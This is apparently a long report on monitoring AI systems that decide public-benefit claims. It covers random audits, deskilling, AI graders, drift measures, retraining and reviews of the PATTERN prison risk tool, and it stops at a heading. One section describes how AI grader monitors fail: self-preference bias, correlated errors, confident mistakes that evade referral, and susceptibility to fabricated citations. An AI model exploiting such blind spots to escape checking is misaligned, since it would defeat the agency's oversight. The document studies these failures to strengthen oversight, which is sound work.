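A system that decides claims alone, as at the invented agency, can also process the set-aside claims without officials seeing its answers. Suppose officials and the system each decide the same 1,000 claims and disagree on 90. Experts find that the system was right on 60 of these and the officials on 30. The system made 30 fewer mistakes, an advantage of three percentage points, give or take about two. The experts should also check some of the claims on which both agreed, because both may have been wrong. Testing a tool that only advises officials requires two separate groups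 of cases, because an official who has seen the advice can't decide the same case as if she hadn't.

This would provide the comparison that the White House budget office's rules don't require. Engstrom and Ho also see it as a way to update models as claimants and circumstances change, and to hold contractors to a performance standard even if they keep their code secret.

Officials may not behave normally when they know they are the comparison group. Those who fear for their jobs might check files with unusual care, while those who like the system might make the decisions they expect it to make. Engstrom and Ho suggest that officials work in teams to make it harder for anyone to skew the result. They also argue that unusually careful work could reveal errors for the system's developers to fix. It could, but the agency would then overestimate how well its officials normally perform.

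### American tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has the same problem as a lender, because it learns how much tax someone owed only if it audits the return. Most of its audits are operational audits, which target returns that look suspicious. A smaller set comes from the National Research Program, which picks returns at random within groups based on income and tax credits and checks them almost line by line. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the programme audited about 15,000 returns a year, though the number was falling.

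The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which it put at $441 billion. It also uses them to train a formula that scores returns for some operational audits. It does not train this formula on the operational audits, which mostly cover the kinds of taxpayers the IRS already suspected. The random audits are still imperfect labels because auditors miss some hidden income, and the IRS adjusts its estimates to allow for this.

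The random audits also helped researchers find out why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for the 2014 tax year, and nearly 72,000 random audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They concluded that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers.

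A possible explanation for the higher audit rate was that Black claimants underpaid by more. Operational audits couldn't settle this, because they provide no information about people the IRS didn't audit. Suppose the IRS audits 1,000 of the 100,000 people in some group and finds that 300 of them underpaid by more than $5,000. If random audits show that 10% of the whole group, or 10,000 people, underpaid by that much, the IRS is auditing 3% of them. Elzayn and colleagues used this type of calculation to compare Black and other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, and found that the IRS still audited the Black claimants more often.

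The researchers then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. The main IRS programme for these claimants looks for people who claim too much in credits, often because a child doesn't meet the legal requirements. The simulated algorithm selected Black claimants more often than others when it targeted these excess claims, but less often when it targeted the largest total underpayment. The biggest underpayments came from people who hid business income, most of whom were not Black. Auditing these people costs more per case but uncovers more unpaid tax. The racial gap in audits therefore came largely from the choice of what to look for, although how the IRS model makes predictions may also have contributed.

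Many of the people selected for random audits have paid the right amount, so auditing them raises no revenue. Henderson and colleagues looked for a method that would raise revenue and measure the tax gap with the same audits. They tested several methods on data from random audits from 2006 to 2014. A "greedy" method, which always audits the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, did well on revenue but gave a substantially biased estimate of the gap. Adding a few random audits greatly reduced the bias but was not guaranteed to remove it.

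Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts the underpayment on each return. The agency can choose to audit the very highest ones automatically.
2. The method sorts the remaining returns into groups with similar predictions.
3. It picks a group by lottery, giving riskier groups a better chance, and then picks a return at random within that group. It repeats this until it has used up the audit budget.
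4. To estimate the total underpayment, it weights each result by the inverse of the return's chance of selection. A return with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance counts a hundred times.

A setting controls how strongly the lottery favours risky returns. Raising it brings in more money but makes the estimate of the tax gap less precise.

A simpler version would suit the invented benefits agency. Suppose staff can identify 4,100 doubtful refusals, of which 1,500 are false, while the other 36,900 refusals contain another 1,500. The agency reviews one in ten of the doubtful files and one in a hundred of the rest, 779 in all. It should find 150 false refusals in the first group and 15 in the second. The weighted total is 150 × 10 + 15 × 100, which gives the correct figure of 3,000. The agency would also find 165 people to pay, compared with about 57 if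 it picked 779 files at random from all the refusals. In this example the two estimates are about equally precise, each with a margin of roughly 750 either way. The method works only if every file has some chance of selection and the agency records that chance.

American agencies must also estimate how much money they pay out in error. In 2018 the White House budget office asked for estimates accurate to within three percentage points, though later guidance gave agencies more discretion. At the invented agency, 3.4% of payments are wrong. An estimate within three points of that could be anywhere from 0.4% to 6.4%, which is too imprecise for managing a programme.

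### Cost, burden and unequal treatment

A large agency has little reason to reject sampling because of the staff time it takes. Reviewing 1,000 files at 20 minutes each takes about 330 hours, a quarter of the time the agency's official spent skimming every refusal. Detecting small changes takes much more time, so most agencies will be able to detect only large ones quickly. When an agency sets cases aside for officials, it also loses whatever time the system would have saved on them.

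The burden on people who have done nothing wrong is more serious. Elzayn and colleagues note that an American tax audit often freezes a person's refund, which is hard on poor households, and can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. About 950 of the 1,000 decisions in the agency's sample would be correct, and those claimants would gain nothing from sending in their payslips again. The agency could reduce the burden by reading the files first, contacting only people whose files leave doubt and a few of the others chosen at random, and continuing to pay everyone in the meantime. It should also compare this burden with that of targeted checks, which can fall repeatedly on the same groups.

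Sampling also treats people in the same position differently. The 30 wrongly refused claimants in the sample would get their money because they were drawn at random, while 2,970 others would not. This is a reason to use the sample to find faults and then search for everyone affected. Prospective benchmarking goes further, since chance determines whether an official or the system decides a claim. This is easy to defend while the agency doesn't know which makes better decisions, and claimants already face a lottery over which caseworker they get. Once the evidence clearly favours one, giving some people the worse option is hard to justify, and the agency should switch to reviewing decisions afterwards. Some experiments are unacceptable from the start, such as jailing randomly chosen defendants to improve a court's data, or releasing people the court has strong reason to think dangerous.

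### Who can still decide a case unaided?

All these methods need people who can decide a case without the system. Engstrom and Ho worry that heavy reliance on AI will erode this expertise, and that people who have worked with a tool may learn to look only for the problems it flags. They suggest including people with substantial experience from before the tool arrived, but this works only until those people retire.

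The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covered a few months and was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Still, the drop was large and appeared quickly in doctors who had learned their skills without AI.

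Studies of office work and flying also provide some evidence. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff lost expertise over several years of relying on automated software. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. Deciding a benefit claim is much more like those mental tasks than like flying by hand.

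None of these studies involved benefits officials. Some skills, such as adding up a claimant's wages by hand, are not worth keeping, but someone must still be able to recognise when a deposit isn't income or when the system doesn't reflect a change in the law.

A sample large enough to measure errors may be too small to maintain those skills. Reviewing 1,000 files a year takes about a fifth of one person's working time. If the invented agency wanted five officials to spend half their time deciding claims unaided, at 30 minutes a claim, they would need about 8,000 claims a year, or 8% of the caseload. New staff would also have to rotate through the group so that the agency still had experts after those five left.

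## AI systems that check other AI systems

Officials deciding claims unaided would cover only a small part of the benefits agency's 100,000 claims a year, but a second AI system could check them all. Researchers call this second system an AI grader, or "LLM-as-a-judge" if it is a large language model.

### How an AI grader works

The agency first writes a standard for correct decisions, usually as a list of questions with fixed answers. For a refusal, the questions might include whether the system used income from the right months and counted only the claimant's own money. The grader receives this standard, the case file and the decision. It answers each question and gives reasons that an official can check against the file. Officials then review the decisions that the grader marks as wrong or uncertain.

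Few governments have published evidence of using one AI system to grade another's decisions. The closest well-documented case is the US Social Security Administration's Insight software, which checks decisions that people wrote. Insight looks for about 30 kinds of quality problem, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022). If a decision cites a rule that depends on age, for example, Insight can compare the rule with the claimant's date of birth in the agency's records. It only raises alerts, and staff decide what to do about them. Appeals staff have had it since late 2017 and hearing offices since late 2018. The agency's internal studies linked its use to better work, but formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited.

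The date-of-birth check works because it uses a fact from outside the decision. A grader given only the first system's data would miss faults in that data, just as an official would.

The US standards institute NIST held workshops on monitoring in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that how to balance automated and human checking was still an open question. Participants also lacked good sets of cases with known right answers, which an agency needs to test a grader.

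### How often graders agree with experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst result, from a Polish experiment. Three language models took the written exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The official examining committee and GPT-4o each marked the answers out of 100. GPT-4o used criteria taken from the committee's documents and a copy of the correct legal analysis.

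| Model sitting the exam | Committee's mark | AI grader's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, and the grader passed all three papers even though it had been given the right answer. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave every paper 0 out of 30 and the grader gave every paper 28. Some of the provisions the models cited did not exist, and others did not apply. The committee said the papers had looked legally sound at first glance, and the grader seems to have rewarded that appearance. Three papers are a tiny sample, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

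Newer graders do well on narrower questions. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether an AI agent had completed small tasks in healthcare administration. Four people judged 60 of the same tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. Two people reviewed each task, and they agreed with the grader in 112 of 120 reviews (93.3%). Half of the grader's 60 verdicts were passes and half were failures. But at the benefits agency, where 95% of decisions are correct, a grader that passed everything would agree with experts 95% of the time. An agency should therefore ask what share of wrong decisions a grader catches and how many correct ones it flags.

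In legal work, AI graders agree moderately with human experts, and the level of agreement depends on the model. Four legal experts reviewed 50 appeal cases for *AppellateGen* (2026). Their agreement with the AI grader on predictions of whether the higher court would reverse the ruling was 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Correlations on the quality of the legal writing ranged from 0.45 for the facts to 0.77 for the verdict. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared ten AI graders with Korean lawyers on 44 problems. The strongest models agreed significantly with the lawyers, while weaker open models agreed much less. This matters to agencies that want to run a small model on their own computers to protect claimants' privacy.

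Human experts' ratings are also an imperfect standard for judging AI graders. In *BriefMe* (2025), one of the researchers reviewed ratings of legal briefs, and the AI grader's seemed more reliable than the expert assessors'. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found that, in online content moderation, a majority vote of three AI graders performed nearly as well as a single trained reviewer, and a majority vote of three human reviewers performed better than either.

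Graders have more trouble with long files and with decisions that depend on discretion. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study conducted with a Canadian child welfare agency, reports that models could not correctly pick out the case notes relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), models ranked households that needed housing help. Their rankings had almost no correlation with official priority scores and predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than those scores did. The official scores were also weak predictors, so the models' poor performance may partly reflect how unpredictable the caseworkers were.

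### Graders that favour their own work

A grader may be too lenient with text that it wrote. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this using criteria that a computer can check exactly, such as an instruction to use no commas. The study measured how often each grader wrongly passed outputs that failed a criterion. Some graders were more than 50% more likely to make this mistake with their own outputs than with those of unrelated models. When grading computer code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so. It was also the most accurate grader on that test, at 97%, so it made few mistakes, but they were heavily concentrated in its own work. Other graders showed little or no such bias.

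*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model could look biased in earlier research simply because its answers were better. Counting only failed outputs also avoids this problem. A majority vote of graders from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Researchers at the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab advise against using the same model to produce and grade an output. They also found that some graders prefer longer answers, and that fabricated citations can sway them.

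### Why two models can agree and both be wrong

Using a grader from another company helps reduce self-preference, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

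Suppose the benefits agency has a second model, also wrong 5% of the time, decide all 100,000 claims again. If its errors are independent of the first system's, it will repeat 5% of the first system's 5,000 mistakes. The table compares this case with one in which the second model repeats 60% of them.

| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on which the two agree | 90,500 | 96,000 |
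| Wrong decisions among these | 250 | 3,000 |
| Claims on which they disagree | 9,500 | 4,000 |
| First system's mistakes among these | 4,750 | 2,000 |

When the two models share errors, agreement rises from 90.5% to 96%, but the agreed claims contain 12 times as many wrong decisions. An agreed decision then has a 3.1% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.3% when the errors are unrelated. That is not much better than the 5% chance for any decision the agency makes. The agency can't tell from the agreement rate whether the models share errors, because it doesn't know how accurate either model is. It can find out only by having people check the agreed claims. If it trained its next system on those claims instead, that system would learn from 3,000 wrong decisions labeled as correct.

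### Sending doubtful cases to people

Referral works only if the grader is less confident when it is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this on 5,003 items, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and medical chatbot replies. They compared language models with two cheap "decision models", which return probabilities without written reasons. They collected 84 of the mistakes that one decision model, Jev, was most confident about. Three language models graded the same items and repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been unrelated. More expensive models from the same companies did so almost as often. Human raters had often disagreed about these items, so some of the "mistakes" may be matters of opinion.

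A cheap grader can save money by deciding the cases where its confidence is high and passing the rest to a stronger model. In tests on the recorded verdicts, this often cut costs by more than half. But with Jev first and the standard language models behind it, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points above that of the best single grader. The cheap grader didn't pass on the mistakes it made with high confidence, and the stronger model would have repeated most of them anyway. Panels of graders were no more accurate than their best member. The content moderation researchers, however, found that a panel beat individual models, perhaps because voting removes one-off mistakes, although it can't remove a mistake that most of the panel shares.

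People are a better second stage if their mistakes differ from the models'. A grader's confidence is a rough guide to which cases they should see. Given one correct and one incorrect verdict, Jev's confidence was higher for the correct one 57–70% of the time on six sets of items with graded scales. On a seventh set, it was no better than chance. An agency that refers only low-confidence cases will therefore miss the confident errors, so it should also refer a random sample of high-confidence cases.

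### Correcting the grader with human checks

A random sample also lets the agency correct the grader's estimate of the overall error rate, using a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the grader flags 6.0% of all 100,000 decisions as wrong. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 6.2% and people find that 5.0% are wrong. The grader's figure is 1.2 points too high in the sample, so the agency subtracts 1.2 points from the figure for the whole caseload:

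6.0% + (5.0% − 6.2%) = 4.8%

The correction doesn't depend on why the grader is wrong, so it also accounts for self-preference and for errors the grader shares with the decision system. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size, meaning that it would be right on average if the sampling were repeated many times.

The agency could simply use the 5.0% that people found. The advantage of adding the grader is precision, and its size depends on how often the grader and the people disagree about individual files. Suppose the grader catches 40 of the 50 wrong decisions in the sample and flags 22 correct ones. They then disagree on 32 files, or 3.2%. The variance of the estimate is

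0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 100,000 + (0.032 − 0.012²) ÷ 1,000

The first term, the uncertainty in the grader's figure for the whole caseload, is tiny. The second term comes from the human sample, where 0.032 is the rate of disagreement and 0.012 is the 1.2-point gap. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of their sum, or 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points from the human checks alone.

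The grader therefore reduces the number of human checks the agency needs, but not by much:

| Margin of error | Human checks without the grader | Human checks with the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points either way | 460 | 310 |
| 1 point either way | 1,830 | 1,250 |
| Half a point either way | 7,300 | 5,360 |

Even with a grader that caught every wrong decision and flagged only 12 correct ones per 1,000 files, the agency would still need about 470 human checks for a margin of error of one percentage point. A poor grader can make the estimate worse. If it caught only 20 of the 50 wrong decisions and flagged 42 correct ones, the margin with 1,000 human checks would be 1.7 points, wider than with no grader. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a remedy called power tuning, which gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they do little to improve the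 estimate. Power tuning is reliable only with a large enough human sample. The paper's software requires at least 15 human labels before it reports results, but that is far too few for this agency, because at an error rate of 5%, nearly half of all samples of 15 would contain no wrong decision.

Most importantly, the method assumes that the human reviewers' answers are correct. The reviewers must choose the files at random and should decide them without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample must come from the same period as the other cases and use the same versions of both systems. Kim and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each pairing of model and grader, so replacing either one calls for new human checks. Staff also can't base the correction on files they used to improve the grader's instructions, because the grader would do better on those files than on the rest.

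### Who checks the standard?

The best argument for an AI grader is that it can check every case. In the example, it flags 6,000 of 100,000 decisions, and about 3,900 of the flagged decisions are wrong. Officials would need 2,000 hours to review them all at 20 minutes each. If they spent the same time reviewing random files, they would find about 300 wrong decisions. The grader still misses about 1,000 wrong decisions among the 94,000 it passes.

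A grader is also fast enough to check a refusal before the letter is sent. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main test, grading all 5,003 items cost about six cents with Jev and about $20 with the most expensive of the three language models, and the slowest took less than two hours. Benefit files are longer, so grading them would cost more, but still far less than an official's time. A grader should also be more consistent than a large team of officials, although one language model gave the same verdict twice on only 71 of 82 items.

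Checking decisions consistently does not help if the standard is wrong. If Australia had used a grader to check that Robodebt's income averaging followed the department's instructions, the grader would have approved thousands of unlawful debts. People checking a random sample against the same instructions would have approved the unlawful debts in it too, and the corrected error rate would have been close to zero. The people who check the sample should therefore decide each case under the law, without relying on the grader's checklist.

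They also need to see enough ordinary cases to notice what the checklist leaves out. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab researchers found that people's criteria change as they read more outputs. Similarly, before the Social Security Administration introduced Insight, its appeals staff studied why cases were going wrong, found unclear rules, and made hundreds of changes to the procedural manual, according to Glaze and colleagues.

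Officials who read only the cases a grader sends them are unlikely to find gaps in the written standard. For example, a claimant's bank account might hold her sister's money. If the standard counts every deposit as income, the decision system refuses her claim and the grader approves the refusal with high confidence, so nobody reviews it. An official who drew her file at random might ask whose money it was and then get the standard changed.

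## Detecting change and retraining the system

Changing the written standard corrects the checklist, but the decision system will keep refusing people until someone changes it too. In a full maintenance cycle at the invented benefits agency, staff record every decision, compare recent claims and results with earlier ones, and raise an alarm when the difference passes a set limit. They then diagnose the cause, make a change, test it, ask a manager to approve it and release it. They keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails.

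Each log entry should hold the data the system used, its output, the official's final decision, and the version of the model and rules. Without version numbers, the agency could not find everyone who was refused because of a faulty version. Incomplete records caused problems for the US Bureau of Prisons with PATTERN, a tool that estimates how likely federal prisoners are to reoffend. Staff at first worked out the scores by hand and digitally recorded only the final risk level. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, when analysts recalculated the levels by computer, more than 20% differed from the recorded ones. To find out why, the analysts had to collect paper forms from regional offices. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

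### Three kinds of change

The cases a system handles sometimes change, which engineers call data drift. For example, if a factory closes, the agency will receive more claims from people with recent wages and redundancy pay, and the system's training data may have included few of these.

Concept drift occurs when the same facts in a file come to indicate something different. Suppose a learned model treats missing payslips as a sign of undeclared work, because most past claimants without payslips had cash jobs. After a crackdown on cash employers, most claimants without payslips have no job. The share of claims without payslips may hardly change, but the model now refuses many eligible people.

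A change in the law alters the correct decision on a fixed date, even if the claimants and their circumstances stay the same. The agency can detect this without statistics if someone reads new legislation and knows which parts of the system depend on it.

The three changes require different repairs. For data drift, the agency may need more training examples of the new kind of claim. For concept drift, it needs recent claims with reliable labels. After a change in the law, it must also correct old labels. If the income limit rises, the files of people who used to earn too much are still labeled "not eligible", so a model retrained on those files would learn the old limit.

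### A drift measure and its blind spots

The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, compares how cases fall into bands in two periods. For each band, staff calculate

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and then add up the results. Here the invented agency compares the monthly incomes of this quarter's claimants with last year's.

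| Monthly income | Last year | This quarter | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 40% | 25% | 0.071 |
| 500–999 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 1,000–1,499 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 1,500 or more | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.151 |

Each band adds zero or more to the population stability index (PSI), so a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is a minor change, 0.1 to 0.25 is worth investigating, and anything higher is a large change. The agency should therefore investigate its PSI of 0.15.

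Now suppose incomes stay the same and parliament raises the income limit. Every new share equals the old share, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the PSI is exactly 0. Applying the index to the system's decisions doesn't reveal the change either, because the system still pays 59% of claims and refuses 41%. Yet false refusals have risen from 3,000 to 5,000 a year, as in the earlier example. The higher limit might eventually attract claimants with higher incomes and push up the index, but until then the agency would wrongly refuse about 170 newly eligible people every month.

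The PSI also misses changes in small groups. If refusals of people with two part-time jobs doubled from 1.2% to 2.4% of all decisions, the faulty rule in the appeals example would cause another 600 false refusals a year, but the PSI would be below 0.01. Conversely, a seasonal rise in claims from people with high incomes could set off an alarm even if the system refused them all correctly. The index is easy to compute because it doesn't need correct answers, but without them it cannot measure errors, so the agency still needs its random sample.

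### What to monitor, and who can act

Rao and colleagues, in their NIST report, sort monitoring into six kinds. The examples here apply them to the benefits agency.

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended, for example by deciding claims correctly. The PSI belongs here.
- Operations: whether the service runs reliably, without outages or gaps in the logs.
- Human factors: how people use the system, such as whether officials read the files before they approve refusals.
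- Security: whether outsiders can attack or misuse it.
- Compliance: whether it follows current laws and standards.
- Large-scale impacts: its wider effects, for example on whether eligible people stop applying.

A drop in accuracy after a change in the law falls under both functionality and compliance. In many agencies different people would handle these, and the lawyers who follow legislation may never see the accuracy figures.

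Participants in NIST's workshops repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring, and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" At the benefits agency, data staff see the PSI, the appeals office sees reversals, and lawyers know about the new income limit. Perhaps only the supplier can change the model, and only a senior manager can suspend it. The agency could send all the alarms to one person and authorize that person to stop automatic refusals while others investigate.

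How often to check is also unsettled. Bill English, chief AI officer at the inspector general's office of the US General Services Administration, argues that annual assessments are no longer enough because AI systems can change significantly within weeks or months (Bordoloi, 2026, *Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says*). He was talking mainly about security. How often an agency should check accuracy also depends on how soon it can learn the right answers.

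### Setting the triggers

*Statement 38* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to test systems periodically, monitor performance and drift against pre-defined metrics, and ensure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene. Agencies must also monitor for unintended consequences, which typically includes checking whether some groups are not using the system at all. *Statement 37* recommends alert thresholds, severity levels, a list of who receives each alert, and a decision matrix that shows which component to update, such as the model itself or the documents that a language model uses.

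The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) gives British police forces similar advice. It recommends having a product manager watch for data drift and concept drift. If a tool crosses a threshold, the force should review, retest and retrain it, and refer it back to the ethics committee. The force should also retrain and retest the tool at regular intervals, even if it hasn't crossed a threshold.

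Neither government sets the thresholds themselves, which makes sense because a facial recognition tool and a benefits system need different ones. The benefits agency might choose these:

| Signal | Limit | First step |
|---|---|---|
| PSI for incomes or decisions | Above 0.1 | Data staff check the sources within a week |
| Random sample review | Error rate two points above last year's | The manager orders a diagnosis |
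| Appeals | Three reversals for the same reason | Staff search for similar refusals |
| New law or court ruling | Any that affects eligibility | Lawyers list the affected rules before it takes effect |
| New version from the supplier | Any | Staff test it before it handles claims |

None of these signals should start retraining automatically. Suppose the PSI of 0.15 arose because the tax authority began to count travel expenses as salary. The incomes in the files would then be wrong, and staff should repair the data feed. A model retrained on the wrong figures would adjust to them, then fail when the tax authority corrected its codes. Routine retraining carries the same risk, so staff should find the cause of any change in the data before retraining the model.

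### Testing, release and going back

Suppose the agency retrains its model and the new version makes 4,500 errors a year instead of 5,000. It might correct 2,000 of the old errors and make 1,500 new ones. The overall error rate of 4.5% does not show that 1,500 people received wrong decisions in cases the old model would have decided correctly.

A small test may not show that the new model is better. On 2,200 claims that experts have already decided, the new model would correct about 44 mistakes and make about 33 new ones. The net gain of 11 has a margin of error of about 17.

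The agency can get a clearer answer by running both models on last year's logged claims, as long as it kept those claims out of the new model's training. The models would disagree on 3,500 of the 100,000 claims. Each claimant is either eligible or not, so exactly one model is right in each disagreement. If experts decided a random 1,000 of the disagreements, they should find that the new model was right in about 571, give or take 31. The review would take about 330 hours and would also show the approving manager what sort of people the new errors affect.

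The agency could then try the new version on a small share of live claims. A month's trial on 5% of claims would cover only about 417 decisions. Even if experts checked all of them and an equal number from the old version, they could reliably detect a change in the error rate only if it had at least doubled. A small trial protects against severe failures such as a broken data feed, but the agency should keep sampling decisions after the full release.

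Before release, the manager should write down which results would make the agency go back to the old version and who can order it. The agency may already have sent letters based on the new version's results, so staff must use the version numbers in the log to find and recheck the affected claims. The agency may also be unable to go back. If the new version applies a new income limit, the old version applies a repealed one, and officials would have to decide the affected claims themselves. The College of Policing advises forces to plan for stopping a tool and to work out what would happen to other systems that depend on it.

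### Who can make the change

An agency that owns its model, code and training data can run the whole cycle itself if it keeps staff who know how, but one that bought its system usually depends on the supplier's timetable and prices. If the agency rents a language model, the supplier may also update the model when the agency wants no change, or withdraw a version that works well. One participant in NIST's workshops described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and checking new features against policy before anyone uses them.

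The contract should therefore let the agency stay on a fixed version and give it enough notice of that version's withdrawal to test a replacement. A year's notice would be worth paying for if testing and approval take nine months. Even a fixed version of a language model can give different answers to the same question, so the agency should run each test case several times. It should also record its instructions to the model and the documents it supplies, because changing either can alter decisions as much as changing the model.

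Data rights determine whether the agency can change suppliers. If the current supplier holds the logs and the corrected labels, a new one would have to start again without them. Under *Statement 38*, Australian agencies must ensure that a supplier does not use their data to improve its own AI systems or other products. This protects claimants' privacy, but a supplier can hardly repair a faulty model without seeing examples of the fault. A contract could allow the supplier to use selected cases only to repair the agency's own version of the model.

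The agency should keep some cases that experts have decided for testing and never show the supplier the answers. A supplier that knew the answers could tune its model to those cases without improving it on others. If the agency rents the model, the case files pass through the supplier's computers in every test, so the contract should also bar the supplier from keeping them.

Agencies have good reason to do their own tests. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the AI FactSheet, a form that American state and local governments use to question suppliers about their products. They analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from suppliers and public bodies. In 22 of the forms, the supplier disclosed little or nothing about its training data. In 21, it gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without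 giving a number. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. Another answered the question about performance by citing the time its product saved in writing reports.

These suppliers filled in the forms voluntarily, and the coalition of governments behind the form published many of them in a searchable registry. Some suppliers treated the forms as advertising, and others had legal or commercial reasons to withhold details. Suppliers may tell a customer more in private. Several people from public agencies wanted to know how a product might change after purchase, including whether it would keep training on city data. One supplier stated that updates occur "frequently", which is too vague to help an agency that has to test each update.

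### PATTERN: four reviews of a prison risk tool

Since January 2020, the US Bureau of Prisons has used PATTERN to sort federal prisoners into four risk levels. The line between low and medium matters most because eligible prisoners who stay at minimum or low risk can earn 15 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved programmes, while other eligible prisoners can earn 10. A 2018 law, the First Step Act, requires the Justice Department to review the tool every year.

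The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the consultants' first review, lists three scoring errors in the published tool and one error in the boundary between minimum and low risk. On one of the women's scales, for example, the points for criminal history ran from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10. The data behind the model were also faulty, because the developers had counted taking part in a programme as completing it and each day of work in the prison industries as a separate programme.

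When the consultants corrected the data and ran the original method again, 37 of the 60 weights changed. About 10.9% of men and 9.8% of women in custody would move to a different risk level. Among the men, 5,130 would move between low and medium risk. Of these, 2,793 would move down to low risk and could earn the extra credit, while 2,337 would move up to medium and lose that chance.

The corrected version predicted reoffending about as well as the faulty one. The faulty version had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.79 and the corrected version 0.75 to 0.79, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. An agency that monitored only overall accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that thousands of prisoners were misclassified.

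The bureau fixed the published scoring errors and reassessed 1,745 people. It kept the faulty weights until April 2022, 15 months after the first review appeared, because the department wanted a committee of experts, outside groups and the attorney general to consider the replacement first. The National Institute of Justice pointed out that the pandemic had already disrupted prison programmes, which reduced the effect on people's credits. Even so, the delay shows that careful approval can prolong the use of a version known to be wrong.

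The reviews also found that, even with corrected data, PATTERN overestimated the risk of general reoffending for Black men compared with white men who had the same score. The difference was not statistically significant for men released in the 2014 and 2015 fiscal years, but it was 2% for 2016 and 3% for 2017. This looks like concept drift, since the same score came to correspond to a different risk, although the change is small and covers only a few years.

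In April 2022 the attorney general raised the boundary between low and medium risk on the general scales. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) gives the reasons, which included making more people eligible for credit and reducing racial disparities. It acknowledges that moving the boundary did not correct the predictions themselves. The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), still found the overestimates.

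That review covers people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019, because the consultants had to wait three years to see who was arrested again. They all left before the bureau began using PATTERN, and the consultants later calculated their scores from old records. So none of the four yearly reviews so far had tested the tool on anyone whose time in prison it had affected.

The same two consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, reviewed the original PATTERN tool, helped to rebuild it and then evaluated the result. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) describes itself as the first external validation of PATTERN. Hester and Labrecque did not design the original tool, and they made its errors public, but someone else should check the version they helped to rebuild.

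### Smart Check: a bias that returned in another form

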